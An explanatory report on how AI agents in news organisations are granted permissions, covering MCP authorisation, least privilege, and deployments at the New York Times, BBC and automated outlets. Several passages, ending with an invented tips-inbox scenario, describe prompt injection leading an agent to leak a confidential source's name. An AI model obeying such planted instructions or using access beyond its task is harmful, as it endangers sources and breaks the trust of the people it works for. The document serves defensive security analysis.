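# Permissions for AI agents inside news organisations: security, accountability and the limits teams set

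## What does it mean to give an AI agent permissions inside a news organisation?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using software tools. A chatbot without tools can only produce text, but an agent connected to a news organisation's systems may be able to search the archive, open files on a shared drive, edit a story or send an email. Its permissions determine which of these it can do. A permission is a right, enforced by a system, to perform a given action on a given resource, such as reading one folder of court documents or editing the sports pages.

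News organisations already set permissions for their staff. A reporter may be allowed to file a story but not to put it on the home page, and advertising staff have no need to open the investigations team's notes. A staff member who decides to open a file also logs in to do it. An agent splits these roles, which causes much of the difficulty with agent permissions. As Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the user who asks, the software that chooses the action, the software that holds the login and the service that receives the request may all be separate.

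### One request, step by step

Suppose a reporter asks an agent what the paper has published about a harbour contract since 2019. To answer, the agent needs a tool, meaning a function it can call, such as an archive search. One way to supply it is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data sources. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions. Under the standard, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and its companion rules on authorisation describe it, the reporter's question sets off this sequence:

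1. The reporter's application asks the archive's server which tools it offers. The server returns a list giving each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The server may leave out tools that this caller has no right to use.
2. The model reads the question alongside the descriptions and picks the archive search, with "harbour contract" as the query and 2019 as the start date. So far the model has only written a request. It has no connection of its own to the archive.
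3. The application sends the request to the server with a credential: the password, key or token by which a system recognises who or what is asking for access. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules this is an access token, and it travels with every request, not just the first.
4. The server checks that the token is valid and meant for this particular server. It also checks the token's scope, which is the set of resources and actions that a credential covers. An invalid or expired token produces one kind of error. A valid token with too narrow a scope produces another, which should name the scopes the request would need.
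5. If the checks succeed, the server runs the search and returns the articles to the application, which passes them to the model. The model then answers the reporter or picks another tool, and the cycle begins again.

A permission takes effect at the fourth step, but that step is not always present. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and its authorisation rules cover only connections over the web. A tool server that the application runs directly on the same computer should instead take its credentials from that computer's settings. An editor therefore cannot tell what limits an agent from the fact that it "connects through MCP". Under the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced in July, each request carries the client's identity, but in the project's example this is only an application's name and version number. Identifying the agent that sent a request does not establish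 whether it may do what it asks for this person and this task.

A refusal at the fourth step is not always final. When an application is acting for a user and its token's scope is too narrow, the rules recommend that it request a token with a wider scope. The reporter who asked about a harbour contract may then have to decide whether to grant more access, with a deadline approaching and an obvious reason to say yes.

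The fifth step has a different weakness. The model receives the articles in the same stream of text as the reporter's question, so it may mistake a sentence in them for an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and it can happen with any material an agent reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. He explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data, and that there may never be a complete fix. Journalists routinely read material from strangers, such as tips, press releases and leaked files. An agent that helps them will read it too, and the harm a planted instruction can do depends on what else the agent can access.

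### Telling an agent not to, and making a system refuse

To keep an agent out of the investigations folder, an editor can write "never open the investigations folder" into its instructions, or an administrator can leave the folder out of the credential's scope. The results usually look identical. But if the agent tries to open the folder anyway, because it misread the task or followed a planted instruction, only the credential's scope will block it.

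Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The software around the model enforces the permission rules. Instructions affect what the model attempts, but not what the software allows. A rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's view, so the model cannot choose it, while a narrower rule leaves the tool visible and blocks particular uses.

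In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee that it won't, and that this guarantee varies with the input and context. If the model correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. They contrast this with a hardware feature that stops anything stored in marked regions of a computer's memory from running as a program. Other defences can rely on that feature because it works every time.

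Read-only access is permission to retrieve information but not to change, send, publish or delete anything. The Model Context Protocol also lets a tool's maker label the tool read-only, but the label is only a hint. A server can display it and still delete files, so anyone who needs a guarantee has to get it from other controls (Model Context Protocol, March 2026). An editor who hears that an agent is read-only should therefore ask how the restriction is enforced. An instruction in the prompt or a label on the tool won't stop a write that the model attempts, but the attempt will fail if the agent's credential doesn't allow writing.

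Instructions are still useful because they reduce how often an agent tries to do something it shouldn't. They can also express things that few permission systems can, such as which of two documents the agent can read is under embargo until Thursday.

### Read, draft, change, send, publish

Write access is permission to change something, including by sending, publishing or deleting. This category is too broad for a newsroom, because it covers both saving a note and sending a breaking-news alert. Distinguishing five separate powers is more useful.

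- **Reading** retrieves information and leaves the original as it was. It still creates a copy somewhere. Unless the newsroom runs the model on its own machines, the text probably goes to a cloud service that may keep it, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US group that trains journalists in digital security, warns.
- **Drafting** creates new material that has no effect until a person uses it: a suggested headline, an unsent reply.
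- **Changing** alters or deletes what already exists. Whether staff can undo it depends on version histories and backups, and on whether the agent could reach those as well.
- **Sending** passes material to chosen recipients. Nobody can reliably get it back.
- **Publishing** puts material before the public under the organisation's name. An editor can correct or remove a story, but not from the memory of those who read it.

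Software does not always divide access along these lines. Google's list of scopes for Gmail includes one for viewing messages and one for sending them. The scope for managing drafts also allows sending, and no scope covers drafts alone. A newsroom that wants an agent to prepare replies for reporters to check must therefore give it a credential that can send them, then block sending another way. Newsrooms may also want to ask the supplier of their content management system (CMS), the software in which they write, edit and publish stories, whether a role that can save drafts can also publish them.

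Gmail also has a narrower read permission that covers labels and headers but not the body of the message. For a reporter with a confidential source, the header may be the most dangerous part because it shows that the two have been in touch, though many offices would consider this level of access a harmless compromise.

### Whose access does the agent use?

With delegated access, an AI agent acts with the permissions of the person using it. The other usual arrangement is to give the agent a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person.

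The Files.Read.All permission in Microsoft's identity system gives very different access depending on how it is granted. As delegated access, it lets an application read only the files that the signed-in user can open, but when granted to the application itself, it covers every file in the organisation. An agent with delegated access can do only what both the application's grant and the user's own rights allow. An agent using a service account is not limited by a user's rights, and Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* describes the result as "fully unconstrained access" to everything the assigned role governs.

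In a newsroom, a delegated agent's access depends on who is using it. It may cover little for a trainee on the features desk, but it includes the investigations files when the investigations editor is the user. That is a sensible default, but it can still be far more than a task needs. An editor who wants one press release summarised may also give the agent access to years of correspondence. With a service account, the agent may have more access than the person using it. If it can search the whole shared drive and anyone on staff can question it, a sports reporter may get answers drawn from personnel files that the reporter isn't allowed to open. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

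A service account can have narrow permissions. One that can only search published articles gives an agent about as little access as possible. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* notes that delegated access is usually a poor fit for jobs that run with nobody signed in, so there is little alternative to a service account for an agent that checks a court's website overnight.

The arrangements also differ in who can approve them. In Microsoft's system, only an administrator can approve access for an application acting as itself. Users can approve delegated access to their own data, though they cannot grant many of the more powerful permissions. Where those settings apply, a journalist acting alone may be able to connect an agent to a mailbox containing information that other people shared in confidence.

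### Least privilege

The standard answer to how much access a program should have dates from 1975. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They reasoned that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine if somebody misuses a privilege. In one of their examples, an airline's reservation clerk can make or cancel a booking for a passenger whose name the clerk can supply, but cannot print the passenger list. A police request for the list has to go to the right level of management. A news organisation has the same interest in controlling who can export its subscriber list or a reporter's contacts.

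The principle depends on somebody knowing what the job is. That is reasonable for a conventional program. The developer of a phone app builds it for a fixed set of tasks and picks permissions to match, and an outsider can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a general-purpose agent has no fixed program to inspect, so the right permissions can't be known until somebody makes a request in everyday language. In their example, an agent is asked to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where software teams track their work. It should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, with no access to anything else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the correct permissions change.

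Suppose an editor asks an agent to add a vote result to the council story. The agent needs to read one document and edit one draft. If the editor then asks whether a rival has covered the vote, the agent needs web access but no longer needs the draft. The system could clear the agent's working memory between the two tasks and set new permissions, which is secure but discards what the agent learned. Otherwise, it has to set the new permissions while the agent's memory still holds text written by outsiders, some of whom may want to influence those permissions.

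It is easy to grant an agent in advance all the access that any likely request might need, but this gives it more access than most individual requests require, a problem known as over-permissioning. The problem is smaller when the agent has a narrower job. An agent that only searches the archive is close to a conventional program, and a team can write its permissions down once. In guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners also advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks, introduce them in stages and enforce strict privilege controls.

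### The systems in a newsroom

To apply least privilege, a newsroom has to know what each system holds. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's list of risky newsroom data includes recordings and transcripts of sources, employees' home addresses and phone numbers, contractors' tax documents, and passwords and other keys. The list does not cover the CMS, the archive, or subscriber and advertising data, but their risks can be inferred from what those systems contain and do.

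| System | What reading can expose | What writing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Little, if it holds only published stories; more if withdrawn articles or unpublished drafts sit beside them | Alter the record of what the organisation published |
| CMS | Unpublished and embargoed stories, lawyers' comments | Change a live story, or publish one that no editor approved |
| Chat | Candid talk about sources, colleagues and legal risk; passwords pasted into messages | Post under a colleague's name |
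| Email | Correspondence with sources, and the fact that it exists | Write to outsiders under a journalist's name |
| Shared drives | Contracts, tax documents, staff details, forgotten notes | Overwrite or delete files, or open them to more people |
| Source material | Identities, recordings, transcripts, leaked documents | Damage the evidence behind a story |
| Subscriber and advertising data | Names, addresses, payments, reading habits; advertisers' rates and unannounced campaigns | Alter accounts, email subscribers, spend an advertiser's budget |

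Material in a real newsroom doesn't divide as neatly as the rows suggest. An interview with a confidential source may begin as a recording on a phone, become a transcript on a shared drive, and turn up in a chat message and then in a note attached to a draft in the CMS. An agent kept out of the folder marked "sources" can still come across source material in these other places. The rows also interact. The MCP maintainers observe that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on what other tools the agent has in the same session. A team that approves access to the archive in March, email in May and web browsing in June may never have considered the risk of giving one agent all three.

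## What access do news organisations give their agents now?

Of the agents that news organisations have publicly described, most search documents or prepare drafts. A few work inside advertising software, and at some small outlets agents publish stories that no editor has read. News organisations readily explain what an agent is for and who checks its output, but they seldom explain what its credential allows, so outsiders often can't tell what else it could do.

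### The Epstein Files Engine

The most detailed account is *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent built by the New York Times. The Times built it in response to the US Department of Justice's release of records on the financier Jeffrey Epstein on 30 January 2026. The records ran to some three million PDF pages, over a thousand recordings, 1.1 million emails and 200,000 images. Nobody could read them all, and keyword search helps most when a reporter already knows which names to try.

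Reporters query the Engine through LibreChat, an open-source chat program that the Times hosts itself and that connects agents to tools through MCP. The Engine's data is in three collections in BigQuery, Google's cloud database. The first contains the January release and earlier Epstein disclosures, such as court files, along with captions that a model wrote for the pictures in the PDFs. The second is the Times's archive, and the third is a feed of headlines about Epstein from other news organisations.

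Suppose a reporter asks what the files contain about a certain banker and how much of it is new. Going by the example queries that Nguyen and colleagues published, the Engine would work like this:

1. The model writes a query that retrieves every page of the release mentioning the banker's name or a variant of it. The query leaves out pages that a filter has flagged as duplicates.
2. It writes a query for the archive, which returns the headline, web address and date of each Times article that mentions the banker.
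3. It writes a query for the headline feed, to find out whether a competitor is following the same lead.
4. The Engine runs the queries separately, and the model turns the results into a report that cites the documents.

The published queries are written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and all use SELECT, the command that retrieves data. SQL also has commands that change and delete data, but Nguyen and colleagues do not state whether the Engine's database account has permission to run them or to read anything in BigQuery beyond the three collections.

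Those rights matter more for the Engine than for an ordinary document chatbot, whose developers fix its queries in advance. The Engine's model writes new queries for every question, so a harmless set of examples doesn't show that the next query will be safe. Unless the account is read-only, the model could delete documents from the collection by mistake, and the Times would need a copy to restore them.

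The Times runs the "self-hosted" chat program, but the records are in Google's cloud, and the duplicate filter uses a Google model to encode their text. Nguyen and colleagues do not name the model that reads reporters' questions and writes the queries, or say which company, if any, receives those questions.

The duplicate filter, which is separate from the agent's permissions, also limits what reporters see. It scores each pair of pages for similarity in wording and appearance, and treats them as duplicates if the combined score is at least 0.92. After the rush, the team checked a sample of 400 pairs and estimated that the filter had caught 86% of the true duplicates, but that only 28% of the pairs it flagged were true duplicates. Since the published query drops flagged pages, a reporter could miss a page that the agent had permission to read.

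Some of the false matches were useful, including copies of the same page with different redactions, where one copy showed a name blacked out in the other. So an agent limited to reading a public release may still reveal information that officials removed from one of the copies.

### Who could use the Engine, and what they were told

The Times widened access to the Engine by letting more people use it. For about a week after the prototype's first question on 1 February, only the Times's AI team could use it. They ran reporters' questions through it and pasted the answers into a shared Google document. Reporters got direct access on 9 February, and by mid-June more than 100 journalists had asked it about 4,500 questions. The team counted roughly 60 reports on particular subjects, of which at least 20 contributed to published articles. In *AI isn’t just a tool. It’s a team sport*, Nguyen (2026)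 put the totals by December at hundreds of journalists and dozens of stories, without explaining the count.

Limiting the agent's access to the database does not limit who can open the shared document. Nguyen recalls more than 20 colleagues looking at it at once and passing it to one another, and by May it had reached its limit of a million characters. Many of the questions that never led to a story concerned living people and unproven allegations. A collection of answers to such questions can be more sensitive than the public files behind it, because it gathers what the files contain about each person in one place.

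The Times told users not to trust the Engine's statistical claims, to treat its reports as fallible, and to verify findings against the cited documents and add original reporting. These are sensible precautions against publishing something false, and Nguyen and colleagues report that most leads failed verification. The precautions do not restrict what the agent can do while it prepares an answer.

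Some reporters also tested the limits by asking the Engine whether an odd result meant that it was reading text underneath a redaction. It replied that it had no instructions to recover such text. That reply doesn't establish whether hidden text entered the database when the team extracted the PDFs, so an administrator would still need to check.

### News Agent: from one investigation to a whole newsroom

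The Engine had one subject and a known set of documents. In late July 2026 the Times launched News Agent, which puts several newsroom agents behind a single interface. *New York Times combines newsroom AI agents in News Agent* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) lists its popular uses as searching the Times's 175-year archive, checking copy against the stylebook, drafting freedom of information requests and analysing large sets of documents. The agents don't write stories. This account is second-hand. It drew on a newsletter by Ulrike Langer, who had spoken to the Times's staff. Media Copilot, the trade site that published it, drafted it with AI, and an editor then revised it.

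Journalists must complete training in legal standards before they can use News Agent. The training may make them more careful with News Agent's output, but it doesn't limit what an agent can access once they log in.

Access within the newsroom matters more as the material becomes more sensitive. The Times's AI team has adapted the Engine's approach to about 155,000 pages of UFO documents from seven countries and to confidential records from Cornell University. The Justice Department's release was public, so it mattered little which Times reporters could search it. It matters a good deal who can query the Cornell records, but Abu-Fadel does not report this.

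Reporters can also build their own agents. News Agent may suggest instructions for these agents, but Rubina Madan Fillion, the Times's deputy editorial director of AI initiatives, says that journalists make the final decisions about how the agents operate. Abu-Fadel does not describe the agents' permissions. An investigative reporter might, for example, build an agent that searches a confidential collection and share the agent with a colleague on another desk. The colleague might then get answers from the whole collection unless the agent switches to the colleague's own access.

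AI tools had broad access to news archives before News Agent. *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (Nguyen, 2025) described Echo, a tool that let any Times journalist use a language model to summarise, transform or extract information from anything the Times owned. Developers across the company could build their own applications on it. The Times had also put a model inside its CMS to suggest alt text, the picture descriptions that screen readers speak aloud. This is a small permission because the model only drafts the text, although it does so in the same software that publishes stories.

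Parts of the 2025 accounts of the Times's tools are already out of date. Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy* reported that several dozen reporters used Cheatsheet, a spreadsheet that runs AI tasks on documents a reporter uploads. A later Times entry in the Online Journalism Awards, under *The New York Times’s A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, put the number of journalists in the hundreds. The Times has also become more open about its tools. In 2025 Zach Seward, whose team guides reporters in using Cheatsheet, declined to tell Digiday which other AI tools the newsroom used, but in 2026 he co-wrote the paper on the Engine.

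Other publishers have set different limits on access to their archives. Abu-Fadel reports that Der Spiegel lets readers search its Nazi Party membership files through ChatGPT and Claude, while Chris Moran of the Guardian has raised concerns about opening internal archives directly to outside AI platforms. These positions are compatible, since a publisher can open one historical collection to everyone and keep an outside company's agent away from the rest of its archive.

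### BBC Eye: collecting material from strangers

The Times's Engine searches documents that staff have already gathered. Haystack, which the BBC's investigations team BBC Eye built with computational journalists at Stanford University, also collects its own material. The team wanted to measure how Russian nationalist groups were organising against migrants. Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes a supervisor agent that passes work to other agents, which fetch posts from Russian social media sites, assess the text and images, and translate a reporter's questions into database queries. Haystack collected 10,000 posts from more than ten groups and produced 55,000 assessments of them.

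The reporter gives the agents instructions at each stage, including which posts to assess and how many. The system's developers had considered letting the agents collect, assess and analyse posts by themselves after a single complex request. They found that instructions at each stage reduced guesswork and kept the research from going in unintended directions, and they wanted a journalist to oversee the agents' decisions.

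Because the agents stop between stages, the reporter does more than read the final answer, and can catch a mistake in collection before the agents base 55,000 assessments on it. The team had earlier struggled to get the supervisor agent to follow a journalist's direction, and dealt with this by giving it examples of correct behaviour and having it ask clarifying questions. Those measures influence what the model attempts, while stopping between stages takes some of the decisions away from it.

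Haystack's work exposes it to more security risk than the Engine's. It has to contact outside websites to collect posts by members of hostile groups, and it reads those posts, any of which could contain a planted instruction. It also adds to the database that reporters later rely on. The BBC team describes reviewing the assessments and the model's reasoning, and checking the leads by hand. The team does not say whether Haystack was logged in to an account when it collected posts, or whether the agent that answers questions about the database could also change it.

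### Drafting next to internal files

At USA Today's network of newspapers and at Newsquest, a British local news publisher, an agent inside Teams and Outlook helps journalists write public records requests. The agent turns a journalist's question into a request and helps direct it to the right agency. The journalist then edits and sends it. This account comes from a marketing page by Microsoft, whose software the publishers use. On that page, Newsquest's head of AI credits the agent with five or six front-page stories.

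According to the same page, the agent can be pointed at internal sources, including sensitive files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's document storage services. Stephen Harding, a senior product manager at USA Today, presents this as an advantage, and it may well be one, because a good records request often depends on knowing what the newsroom has already obtained. But the request goes to an outsider, often the body the reporter is investigating. If the agent draws on sensitive files to write it, it could include a detail from them, which the journalist would have to notice before sending the request.

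Microsoft doesn't say which files either publisher has connected. It also doesn't say whether the agent's credential prevents it from sending the letter, or whether the journalist sends it only because the publishers designed the workflow that way.

Mediahuis, a Belgian newspaper group, is testing a longer chain of agents. Aspen Digital, part of the US think tank the Aspen Institute, describes a version in which one agent may scan feeds from parliament, another drafts the story, and others check its facts and review it for legal problems. No reporter works on these routine stories, but a human editor reads the result and makes the final decision.

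Splitting the work among agents could make it easier to apply least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access it needs. An agent that scans parliamentary feeds doesn't need to open the CMS, and a fact-checking agent doesn't need to edit the story it checks. But this only works if each agent has its own credential. If they share one, every agent has all the access that any of them needs, including an agent that follows a planted instruction. Aspen Digital does not report whether Mediahuis's agents share a credential.

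Opy Morales, director of AI strategy at Infobae, a large Spanish-language news site, told Aspen Digital that the company designs its systems "so that AI never publishes directly" and that a human editor sees every output before publication. The wording suggests that software enforces this rule, although Morales doesn't explain how. Aspen Digital observes that each newsroom is setting its own threshold for overseeing agents, with no sign of an industry-wide standard.

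### Advertising systems and a logged-in browser

Some of the more powerful access is in sales departments, although newsrooms attract most of the public discussion. DPG Media, which owns newspapers, magazines and broadcasters in Belgium and the Netherlands, has connected agents to its order management system and its ad server, the software that delivers advertisements to readers. In Digiday's *How publishers are actively testing agentic AI to hike productivity*, DPG's chief digital officer, Stefan Havik, says sales staff can draft a client email from the ad server with the relevant details filled in. The agents also report how sales compare with revenue goals. A handful of employees had built agents, and roughly 3,000 used them, half of them daily.

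From this description, DPG's agents retrieve commercial data and write emails. Digiday says staff can draft an email "directly to the client", but it is unclear whether the agent or a person sends it. Digiday does not report whether the agents can also change orders, which could allow them to commit an advertiser's money or stop a campaign.

Hearst, the US publisher, has tested a computer-use agent, which operates a browser and other programs much as a person would. Michael McCarthy, who runs AI for Hearst's advertising sales, gave the agent tasks. His example was logging it in to his LinkedIn account and having it research a list of companies. He said the attraction is that "you can get up and walk away".

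An agent using someone's logged-in browser session has delegated access with almost no restrictions. A token for a particular service can be limited to searching, but a browser session usually lets the agent do everything the session's owner can do on the site, and the website may be unable to distinguish the agent's clicks from the owner's. Reading company profiles on LinkedIn is low-risk, but the same session would also let the agent send messages and edit the owner's profile. The main limit is then an instruction to stick to research, and the person who might notice a mistake is no longer watching.

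Hearst's sales staff also use AI tools that draw on client information and pricing. An agent with access to those tools and a logged-in LinkedIn account in the same session could read confidential prices and send them to somebody. Digiday does not report that Hearst has combined the tools and the account in this way.

The DPG and Hearst accounts appear to date from 2025. Hearst was running early tests at the time, and Reuters, whose head of AI strategy spoke to Digiday for the same article, had not yet decided how it would use agents in its own work. These accounts are not a reliable guide to what the three companies permit now.

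### Agents that can publish

A small group of outlets has given agents the power that Infobae withholds. Jindex.ai, a database of AI projects in journalism, lists about 30 news outlets built around AI from the start. Kahn (2026) interviewed people behind five of them for *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* and found that some have an editor review every story, while others leave nearly the whole process to software.

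RuntimeWire, which the US technologist Ryan Merket founded in May 2026, published news of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents three hours before the technology magazine Wired did. Merket noticed the disclosure in a live transcript from a security conference and gave the transcript to his own agents. They compared it with official material, information about the speakers and records of earlier incidents. Merket decided the disclosure was newsworthy, and RuntimeWire published the first version of the story about six minutes after he supplied the transcript.

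In that case a person chose the story. RuntimeWire also publishes one category of material automatically, and Merket, who puts his own byline on everything, decides what belongs in that category. The system holds a story if the evidence is thin, if it can't verify the account or if it can't attribute a central fact. Ordinary software might detect a missing attribution, but deciding whether evidence is thin takes judgement, and Merket does not explain what makes that judgement.

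Redazione Zero, an Italian general news site, goes further. Its publisher, the software developer Emilio Salmeri, writes the rules but does not choose, read or approve stories before they appear. The process runs as follows:

1. Each morning two agents, one using an Anthropic model and the other an OpenAI model, gather news independently.
2. Automated checks filter what they have found.
3. The system selects stories and writes them under a public editorial charter. The charter bans crime and court reporting, medical advice and information on dosages, and forbids identifying minors.
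4. Separate AI verifiers check the articles and block publication if they detect an error.
5. A final AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

An article that fails the verifiers' check is not published. But the check works only when a verifier detects the problem, and the verifiers are themselves language models. Separate verifiers should catch more errors than the writing model would by checking its own work, though the models could still miss the same errors or rely on the same mistaken source.

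The charter's bans cover whole subjects in which a mistake could seriously harm someone. They are simpler to apply than a general standard of accuracy, but a person or system still has to identify crime stories. A report on a politician's corruption trial is plainly a crime story, while one on the same politician's resignation may be harder to classify.

A person becomes involved again after publication. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, reports that readers can challenge an article and receive a response within 48 hours, and that Salmeri makes the final decision on corrections and withdrawals. Redazione Zero has published four corrections, one involving a misinterpreted fact-check. A reader can't calculate an error rate from these without knowing how many articles it has published and how many errors went unreported. Kahn's reporting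 did not include an independent audit of any outlet's accuracy.

Other outlets let agents publish some stories but not others, depending on the type of story or a score. Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, automatically publishes routine items that it aggregates from RSS feeds, the machine-readable lists of new articles that websites provide. More consequential coverage goes to a person, and the founder edits and fact-checks every draft about a town hall meeting. Sorting stories by feed is practical because software can check which feed an item came from far more reliably than it can judge whether a story is sensitive. The outlet still has to choose its feeds carefully, since a routine source may occasionally carry an accusation against a named person.

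Moj Kraj, a Croatian site that uses over 2,000 sources to cover more than 124 localities, scores its drafts on neutrality and other factors. Of roughly 100 drafts a day, 20 to 30 score high enough to be published. Abu-Fadel does not report whether anyone reads these drafts before publication. At *Journal Métro* in Montreal, the editor-in-chief is the only human employee and verifies every AI-generated draft.

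Some fully automated sites disclose less about their safeguards or attract more opposition. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, has described ProofPress, a platform that promises automatic verification and uses software agents for every phase from tracking sources to publication. Another of its articles, *The newspaper without journalists*, covers complaints against We-News, a site with AI-generated articles and invented bylines. Even if the site checks its articles, readers who find a mistake can't contact an invented author.

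The outlets that let agents publish appear to give them fairly harmless material to read. Kahn and Abu-Fadel describe agents that work from news reports, feeds, transcripts and official material, and neither mentions confidential sources or subscriber records. Larger organisations tend to give agents valuable internal material but let only staff publish. A serious leak requires both sensitive information and a way to send it out, and each arrangement leaves out one of these. The sales and records-request agents come closer to having both, because they can work with internal information while preparing messages to outsiders.

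### The deployments compared

The table orders actions roughly from least to most powerful. The last column lists details missing from the accounts used for each row.

| Organisation | Task | Systems reached | Most powerful action described | Human step | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times: Epstein Files Engine | Answer questions about the Epstein records | Three database collections | Retrieve records and write a cited report | Reporter checks documents and adds original reporting | Rights of the database account; model that writes the queries |
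| BBC Eye: Haystack | Collect and assess social media posts | Russian social media sites; project database | Fetch posts and add assessments to the database | Reporter directs each stage; staff verify leads | Any login used for collection; right to alter stored evidence |
| New York Times: News Agent | Search, check style, analyse documents, draft records requests | Archive, stylebook, large document collections | Draft a records request | Legal training before access; reporter verifies findings | Models; who can query which collection; access of reporter-built agents |
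| USA Today and Newsquest | Prepare public records requests | Teams and Outlook; internal files if staff connect them | Draft a letter to an outside agency | Journalist edits and sends | Which files; whether the agent's credential allows sending |
| Mediahuis (test) | Produce routine news | Parliamentary feeds; other systems unclear | Draft and check a complete story | Editor makes the final decision | CMS access; whether each agent has its own credential |
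| DPG Media (about 2025) | Support advertising sales | Order system and ad server | Prepare a client email, and possibly send it | Sales representative starts the task | Who sends; whether agents can change orders |
| Hearst (test, about 2025) | Research sales prospects | Browser logged in as an employee | Navigate websites under the employee's account | Employee sets the task, then may leave | Technical limits on messages, edits or purchases |
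| Tucson Daily Brief | Aggregate and draft local news | RSS feeds; publishing software | Publish routine items | Person reviews higher-stakes stories | How software separates routine items from the rest |
| RuntimeWire | Research, write and publish news | Public records and source material; publishing software | Publish some stories automatically | Founder sets the rules and chooses some stories | What decides that evidence is too thin |
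| Redazione Zero | Select, write, check and publish news | News sources; publishing software | Publish without human review | Publisher sets rules and rules on corrections | Which agent holds the publishing credential; how often verifiers miss errors |

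## How does too much access turn into harm?

Over-permissioning causes harm only when an agent uses access its task didn't require, and that can happen without an attacker. An agent with a powerful tool can cause harm through an ordinary mistake, and an agent working as designed can still retrieve a file its user was never meant to see. Outsiders can also plant instructions in what an agent reads, or get an agent to do something they have no right to do themselves. A group of agents can hold a dangerous combination of permissions even if each agent's own permissions look harmless.

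### A mistake with a powerful tool

An agent's mistake can do more harm when its credential allows more than the task requires. Suppose an editor asks an agent to clear out the old drafts of the budget story. The agent searches the CMS for "budget", finds eleven items, and takes "old" to mean anything nobody has edited this month. Two of the eleven are live articles. If the agent's credential lets it delete only drafts, the CMS blocks those two deletions and the editor sees an error message. If the credential covers everything the editor can delete, the same mistake removes both articles from the site.

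Credentials often cover too much because, as *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) describes it, developers building a demonstration use a broad key or service account to get it working as quickly as possible, and the same access then goes into production. One reasoning error by the agent can then delete the wrong record, send a message to the wrong person or trigger a payment. These cases are hypothetical and come from an opinion article, but a simple misunderstanding could cause any of them.

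RK also argues that a more capable model would not remove the problem, because the cause lies in the systems around the model. That is only partly right, since a model that misreads one request in ten thousand will delete fewer articles than one that misreads one in a hundred. But each mistake can do as much damage, and a newsroom that rarely sees mistakes will probably give the agent bigger jobs. An agent told to correct the spelling of a councillor's name throughout the archive might alter 400 articles about somebody else with a similar name before anyone checks the first change.

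### Files that the user could open but never did

Most people can open far more files than they know about, and an agent with delegated access can open the same files. Suppose a manager saves a list of possible redundancies in a shared folder and mistakenly leaves the folder open to all staff. Nobody has any reason to look there. Five years later, a reporter asks an agent what the company has on file about the newsroom's budget. The agent searches everything the reporter's account can open, finds the list and quotes from it.

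The agent did what the reporter asked, and the reporter had the right to open the file. The manager made the mistake, but it did no harm for five years because finding the list would have taken a long and pointless search. An agent makes such searches quick and easy, so old permission errors start to matter all at once. In a newsroom, the stray file could just as easily be a transcript of another reporter's interview with a confidential source. If the reporter then pastes the agent's answer into a shared document, it may reach more people than the file ever did.

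The Freedom of the Press Foundation's guide to agents warns journalists that an agent's terms and conditions, or bugs in its code, may give it access to data they would assume was off-limits. The guide identifies the same risks in the AI features that now come with operating systems: Apple Intelligence on Macs and iPhones, Copilot on Windows and Gemini on many Android phones. Apple's system handles most basic requests on the device, while Copilot and Gemini share significant amounts of data with their makers' cloud servers. Some of these features are hard to switch off. A newsroom that carefully limits what one agent can read may therefore still have other assistants, which nobody has reviewed, running on its reporters' laptops and phones.

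### Instructions planted in the material

Prompt injection adds an attacker, who plants text that can lead the agent to call a tool. The server that receives the call checks the agent's credential, finds it valid and carries out the request. It cannot detect that the request originated with the attacker.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in a simulated smart home, where one agent handled visitors' messages and controlled the front door. Owners could open the door, while guests had much more limited rights. The researchers combined an owner's harmless request to read the guests' messages with a guest's instruction to open the door. They found the attack still highly feasible against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist such instructions. A newsroom's tips inbox has the same weakness if anyone can leave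 a message there and the agent that reads the messages also has access to another system.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation explains that prompt injection is particularly dangerous for agents because they often have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. A leak requires all three, but an agent that reads untrusted content and can edit the CMS could damage a published story even without access to private data or a way to send it out.

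### An invented example: the tips inbox

In this invented example, a newspaper has a public email address for tips and an AI assistant that can read the tips inbox, search the newsroom's shared drive and send email. Each permission has a sensible purpose. Every morning the duty editor asks the assistant to summarise the overnight tips, check the drive to see whether a colleague is already working on any of them, and thank the senders.

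A company that runs care homes has learned that the newspaper is asking questions about it, and wants to know who has been talking.

1. The company sends in a tip about a planning dispute. The message also contains text meant for the assistant.
2. The duty editor asks for the usual summary, and the assistant opens the message along with the others.
3. The model mistakes the planted text for part of its job.
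4. It searches the shared drive for the care-home story. Its credential covers the drive, so the search succeeds and returns a reporter's note of a phone call with a nurse, including her name.
5. It emails the note to an address supplied in the planted text. The mail system accepts the message because the assistant may write to anyone.
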